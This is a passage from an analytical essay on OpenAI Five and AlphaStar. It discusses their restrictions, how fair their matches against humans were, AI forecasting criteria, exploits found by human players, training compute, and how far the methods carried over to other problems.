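C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. (Irpan gives 9,801,792 because his formula contains an extra factor of two, though the product already distinguishes which team has which heroes.) With the full pool, the number is

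C(117, 5) × C(112, 5) ≈ 2.2 × 10^16

or about 4.6 billion times as many. This directly affects how OpenAI Five picked its heroes, since it relied on an estimated chance of winning for every possible line-up. A computer that could evaluate all the line-ups from 17 heroes in one second would need about 145 years for the full pool. As Irpan observed, the full game would have required a different method, probably a learned one.

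The count says much less about how hard the full game is to play, because a system can apply what it learns about a hero in one line-up to many others. OpenAI tested this by training agents with pools of different sizes. With 80 heroes, early training ran at about 0.8 times the speed it did with 17. Berner and colleagues inferred that a system trained on the larger pool could reach a similar level with roughly 20% more training. (A speed of 0.8 strictly means 25% more.)

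This reply is useful but limited. As Berner and colleagues acknowledge, the slowdown might grow later in training. More seriously, every agent was tested only in games with the smallest pool, of five heroes. The experiment therefore shows that training with 80 heroes barely slows an agent's progress with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75. Some heroes may also be much harder to learn than others. Even among its own 17 heroes, OpenAI Five rated Earthshaker poorly because it had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities, which human players value.

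The restrictions applied to both teams but hurt OG more. OpenAI Five had trained for exactly this version of the game, while OG had become champions at the full game, and much of their knowledge concerned heroes they could no longer pick. Their defeat shows that OpenAI Five was extremely good at a large part of Dota 2. It is reasonable to guess that the same approach would have mastered the rest, but OpenAI never tested this.

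In its final test, AlphaStar played all three races with all their units, and its network made the choices that OpenAI had left to scripts. Its one notable limit was that, of the seven maps in use, it played only the four it had trained on. The ladder's rules allow this, since human players may also rule out maps as long as they keep at least four.

### Could any match be fair?

Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven ways in which a match between a human and a machine can be unequal. Applied to these two systems, they look like this:

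| Dimension | What would have to be equal | OpenAI Five and AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form and amount of information | Both received data instead of a screen image |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | Neither used a mouse or keyboard |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Both had far more practice than any human |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have compiled | AlphaStar had human recordings; OpenAI Five had scripts and precomputed line-ups |
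| Computing power | Energy use, cost or another measure | No agreed way to compare a computer with a brain |
| Psychology | Exposure to fear and fatigue | Only the humans had to cope with these |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | Only the humans had it |

In contests between people, only the first two usually count as questions of fairness. People admire a player who knows more or stays calmer than an opponent, yet may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a human, with a human's body and history. They therefore reject the idea that winning any single game can establish human-level intelligence.

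Some matches were fairer than others. Between December 2018 and October 2019, DeepMind made AlphaStar's matches fairer by restricting it to a camera view and tightening the limit on how fast it could act. These changes made the later results more informative, though many differences between AlphaStar and human players remained.

Canaan and colleagues also argue that an unfair advantage in a game can be an asset outside it. If a job requires many quick actions using more information than a person could take in, nobody would want to slow the machine down. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the first AlphaStar was useless, but not to Korzekwa, who wanted to know whether AI could make better decisions than people, since everyone already knew computers were faster. DeepMind had presented the wins over TLO and MaNa as evidence of better decisions, so it was fair to judge the wins by that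 standard.

### How the criterion changes a forecast

These details affect how people measure the pace of AI. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dated professional-level play to 2018 because of the win over MaNa. He added that AlphaStar compares less favourably with humans if it may not give commands faster than a person can. Under that condition, the date would move to the 2019 ladder results at the earliest.

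An earlier forecast set a stricter standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. For StarCraft II, the system had to beat the best human players at least half the time while receiving only a video of the screen. Korzekwa reports that the median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2021. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives two later dates for the 2016 answers, 2022.5 and 2023.3.

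AlphaStar appeared two to four years before the experts expected AI to win at StarCraft, in the early 2020s, but it did not meet their condition about video, and its ladder results did not meet their condition about the best players. Vinyals told reporters that 50 to 100 people could probably still beat it, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). The later exhibition wins over Serral came closer to meeting the condition about the best players, but five games against one champion are a small sample.

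How much the missing video matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. Canaan and colleagues warn that requiring researchers to solve computer vision first would prevent progress on the parts of a game that people find interesting, such as strategy. After talking to machine learning experts in 2019, Korzekwa had the impression that adding vision was within reach. AlphaStar could therefore reasonably count as a near success in a forecast about strategy, but not in one about a machine that plays as a person does. The surveyors kept the stricter version, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) still lists the StarCraft II milestone with the video condition.

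## Did the skill hold up, what did it cost, and did the methods carry over?

A player who faces a system only once or twice has little chance to learn how to beat it. OG played two games against OpenAI Five, and MaNa faced a different AlphaStar agent in each of his first five games. With more games, a player may find an exploit, a tactic that targets a weakness in the system. The tactic could keep working because neither system learned from its games against people.

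### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five Arena, the public test that followed the match against OG, ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Players often quit when they were losing, and some quit as soon as hero selection had gone badly, but a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without any of the abandoned games, the win rate is

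(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

This correction understates OpenAI Five's skill, because OpenAI Five would have won most of those games anyway. Even so, it lost only about one in 98 finished games.

A win rate averaged over thousands of teams can hide an exploit, because the average team played only two or three games. One team won ten games in a row by spreading its attacks across the map. Luck is unlikely to explain the streak, since a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and OpenAI Five was losing about 1% of its games overall. The tactic also fits Berner and colleagues' report that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, because heroes gathered for one fight cannot defend several places at once.

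The other 28 winning teams had at most 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won only once. Most of the losses were therefore isolated, and the tactic that won ten games did not spread widely over the four days.

It is fair to call OpenAI Five robust, since thousands of strangers could try anything they liked against it and almost all of them failed. But somebody found a weakness within four days, and because the system never learned from its defeats, it would keep losing to anyone who knew about that weakness. This matters more than its overall record wherever opponents have time to practise and a reason to share what works. OpenAI switched the system off on 22 April, so nobody learned how it would have fared after opponents had studied it for a month.

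### MaNa's live win

AlphaStar lost only one of its first 11 games against professionals, to MaNa in a live match on 24 January 2019. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reported the loss as a hopeful sign for humans. DeepMind described this version of AlphaStar as a prototype that had to control a camera and had trained for only seven days. MaNa won by harassing it after finding that it did not manage its units sensibly in response.

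Korzekwa considered three possible causes:

- **The camera.** The prototype seemed worse than earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It now had to remember what was happening elsewhere instead of seeing it all the time.
- **Too little training.** It had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO. In DeepMind's internal games, those agents lost 94% of the time to the ones that later beat MaNa.
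- **Flaws that had been there all along.** Every agent may have had weaknesses that a skilled person could find within a few games, and by the sixth game MaNa had found one.

Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most, but he could not rule out older flaws because he could not tell whether any agent had ever used MaNa's tactic in training. Professionals rarely win by making an opponent repeat an obvious mistake, because good human players stop making it. MaNa had said after his December defeats that his play relied on "forcing mistakes" and exploiting human reactions.

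The three causes also overlap, since less training leaves less time to fix an agent's flaws. A public series between MaNa and a fully trained camera version could have separated their effects, but DeepMind instead tested its next version anonymously on the ladder.

### What the ladder could not measure

To look for an exploit, a player has to recognize AlphaStar and play it again. The ladder's matchmaking and AlphaStar's anonymous accounts prevented both. Vinyals and colleagues state that the evaluation did not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They chose these conditions to estimate its strength against opponents who were not adapting to it.

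DeepMind strictly enforced AlphaStar's anonymity. In the test midway through training, players identified AlphaStar after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the test early although AlphaStar's rating was still rising. This prevented players' knowledge of their opponent from affecting the rating, but it also ended the test just when they could have started to study how AlphaStar played.

Some players did study recordings afterwards. Korzekwa describes a match in which Lowko, a Dutch streamer from the top 2% of players, beat an account that was probably AlphaStar. Near the end, Lowko noticed his opponent doing strange things, such as flying workers into his base to fight. He learned only from the recording that it had never used control groups, the hot keys every strong human player uses to select units, and he could not ask for a rematch.

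DeepMind did measure exploitability among its own agents. In small experiments on one map, it scored how well one league performed against another, where a higher score means the league is harder to exploit. A league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters, which are trained to find the main agents' weaknesses, raised the score to 35%, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on. These results are good evidence that league training removes weaknesses that other programs can find. But those programs all started as copies of the same model trained to imitate human play, and people may look for weaknesses elsewhere.

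AlphaStar's most open test came on 1 and 2 November 2019, when visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, could play against it. mxdwn Games (2019) reported that J. Allen Brack, then Blizzard's president, told them at the opening ceremony, "You will not win". Most visitors were far below professional level, so their defeats would reveal little about whether players could exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses. The five exhibition games against Serral are more interesting because he knew he was playing AlphaStar.

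AlphaStar's four wins in five games against a former world champion are impressive, but they are weak evidence of robustness. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run win rate against him runs from 28% to 99%. In the game it lost, it failed to adapt, which is the kind of mistake a player could learn to provoke.

### What the training cost

Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, when it beat OG. This covers only the processors that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the training run's cost. The processors that chose actions in the training games accounted for another 30%, running the games for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The estimate also leaves out small side experiments and work that OpenAI abandoned when it restarted the training.

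By OpenAI's count, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by then. A person who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three. The training log makes the figure believable. By 5 April 2019 the system had completed about 220,000 rounds of 32 updates, and each update used between one and three million steps of play, each 0.133 seconds long. With an average of 1.5 million steps, that comes to

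220,000 × 32 × 1,500,000 × 0.133 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 s ≈ 45,000 years

AlphaStar's total computation is harder to state because DeepMind published the hardware but not the number of operations. Each of 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. "TPU" here must mean a device with eight cores, because Vinyals and colleagues describe 16 eight-core devices per agent for choosing actions and 128 more cores for learning, a total of 256 cores. A single chip of that generation has two cores, so the 12 agents used 1,536 chips, four times as many as if each TPU were one chip. Each agent also had 16,000 games running at once on ordinary processors.

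The same description allows a rough estimate of practice time. Each agent's learning program processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 steps a second were new. At 370 milliseconds per step, 44 days of training is about 1,100 years of StarCraft II per agent, or about 13,000 years for the league. Training figures for DeepMind's January version support this estimate. Its agents played up to 200 years each in 14 days on half the hardware, which scales to about 1,260 years over 44 days on the full hardware.

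These projects were large for 2019 but are small by today's standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. That is about 7,500 times OpenAI Five's figure, though this somewhat overstates the difference because OpenAI Five's figure omits the computing that produced its practice games. Grok 4 can attempt many kinds of task, while OpenAI Five could play only one game, with 17 heroes.

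### Why the second run was cheaper

Much of OpenAI Five's cost came from building the system while training it. Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions. Restarting after every change would have been too expensive, so the team developed a technique it called surgery. When engineers enlarged the network, they set the connections leading out of the new parts to zero, so the larger network at first behaved exactly like the old one. It then learned to use the new parts through further training. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times, and the network grew from 43 million adjustable numbers to 158 million.

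Rerun, a later system that beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, was trained from the start with the final code and game version. Its training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five used, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI Five had levelled off, so surgery, the method used to continue its training after changes to the code and game, had evidently preserved its skill but limited how good it could become.

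Repeating the achievement took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing. OpenAI could not have done it with so little the first time, because Rerun depended on what the team had learned during the original ten months. But the result also shows that Dota 2 does not require 770 petaflop/s-days.

Some of Rerun's computing also went toward finishing sooner. In small experiments on early training, runs with eight times as much data per update reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast. A slower run might therefore have needed about a third of the computing but, by OpenAI's estimate, taken five months instead of two. The team suspected that large updates help more later in training, so the actual reduction in computing might have been smaller.

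The need for practice was harder to reduce. When OpenAI's training program used each piece of game data two or three times, learning took about twice as long. With eight uses, the system might never learn to play competently. Data that was only a few minutes old also slowed learning noticeably. These experiments covered only about the first week of training at a small scale. The problem also lies partly in OpenAI's choice of algorithm, since AlphaStar used its data twice with a method designed to correct for old experience. Still, OpenAI's method needed a constant supply of new games, so it could not have relied on a small collection of recordings.

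### Where the method could work

This need for new games explains why OpenAI limited its prediction to two-sided, zero-sum contests that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once (Berner et al.). In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Few real problems meet all of these conditions. Simulated air combat comes close, as does an exercise in which one program attacks a computer network and another defends it, but even there the trained system is only as good as the simulation. Driving is not zero-sum, because other drivers are not trying to make anyone crash, and neither is a negotiation that has outcomes that suit both sides, as most do. In zero-sum self-play, a copy of the system is a useful opponent because it exploits any mistake it can. Copies that cooperate may instead settle on habits that strangers do not share. In its January announcement, DeepMind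 named weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding as possible uses, none of which involves an opponent.

The hypothesis concerns where the whole recipe should work, but parts of the recipe have worked elsewhere. OpenAI used the same software, Rapid, to train a robotic hand, which had no opponent but could be simulated in large numbers. In 2019 OpenAI trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and Berner and colleagues list that project among those that matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their own.

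OpenAI Five's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), was more widely reused. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. OpenAI had published it in 2017 and later used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with rewards based on human ratings. PPO did not originate in the Dota 2 project, but the project provided early evidence that the algorithm keeps working at a very large scale.

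DeepMind and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, trained cars with a forerunner of AlphaStar's league training, but no network that had learned StarCraft II drove a car. They used population-based training, in which many networks train side by side and altered copies of the better ones replace the worse ones. Digital Trends (2019) described this as the method created for StarCraft II, but it is older than AlphaStar, and DeepMind presented the league as an extension of it.

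In all these cases people reused software or an algorithm but trained the new system from scratch, so the hand used nothing OpenAI Five had learned about Dota 2. The best documented transfer of a trained skill is surgery, which carried OpenAI Five's ability from one version of Dota 2 to the next. OpenAI moved it to a new version eight days before the match against OG. That transfer stayed within one game and required engineers and further training. When Blizzard changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before the test, DeepMind avoided the new maps instead of adapting AlphaStar to them.

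### Later systems that play such games

Other researchers continued with StarCraft II. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists two systems from 2020, SCC and Tencent's TStarBot-X, whose titles both refer to greater efficiency. It also lists DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged*, which used offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded games without playing new ones. All three are still specialists, whereas the player in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, is a model that learned mainly from text.

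The most ambitious proposal of this kind involves League of Legends, a game between two teams of five that closely resembles Dota 2. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, proposed that its planned model Grok 5 play the best human team in 2026. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reactions and clicks would be no faster than a person's. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted and that a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it. No report of the match had appeared by early December 2026.

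Musk's conditions would address most of the complaints about what the 2019 systems could see and how fast they could act. He also said that Grok 5 should be able to play any game by "reading the instructions and experimenting". The significance of a win would depend heavily on how much experimenting he allowed. If the model could play League of Legends for thousands of years in private, a win would largely repeat what OpenAI Five did. If it had only as many games as a human beginner needs to become competent, it would have to bring most of its skill from elsewhere, which neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar did.
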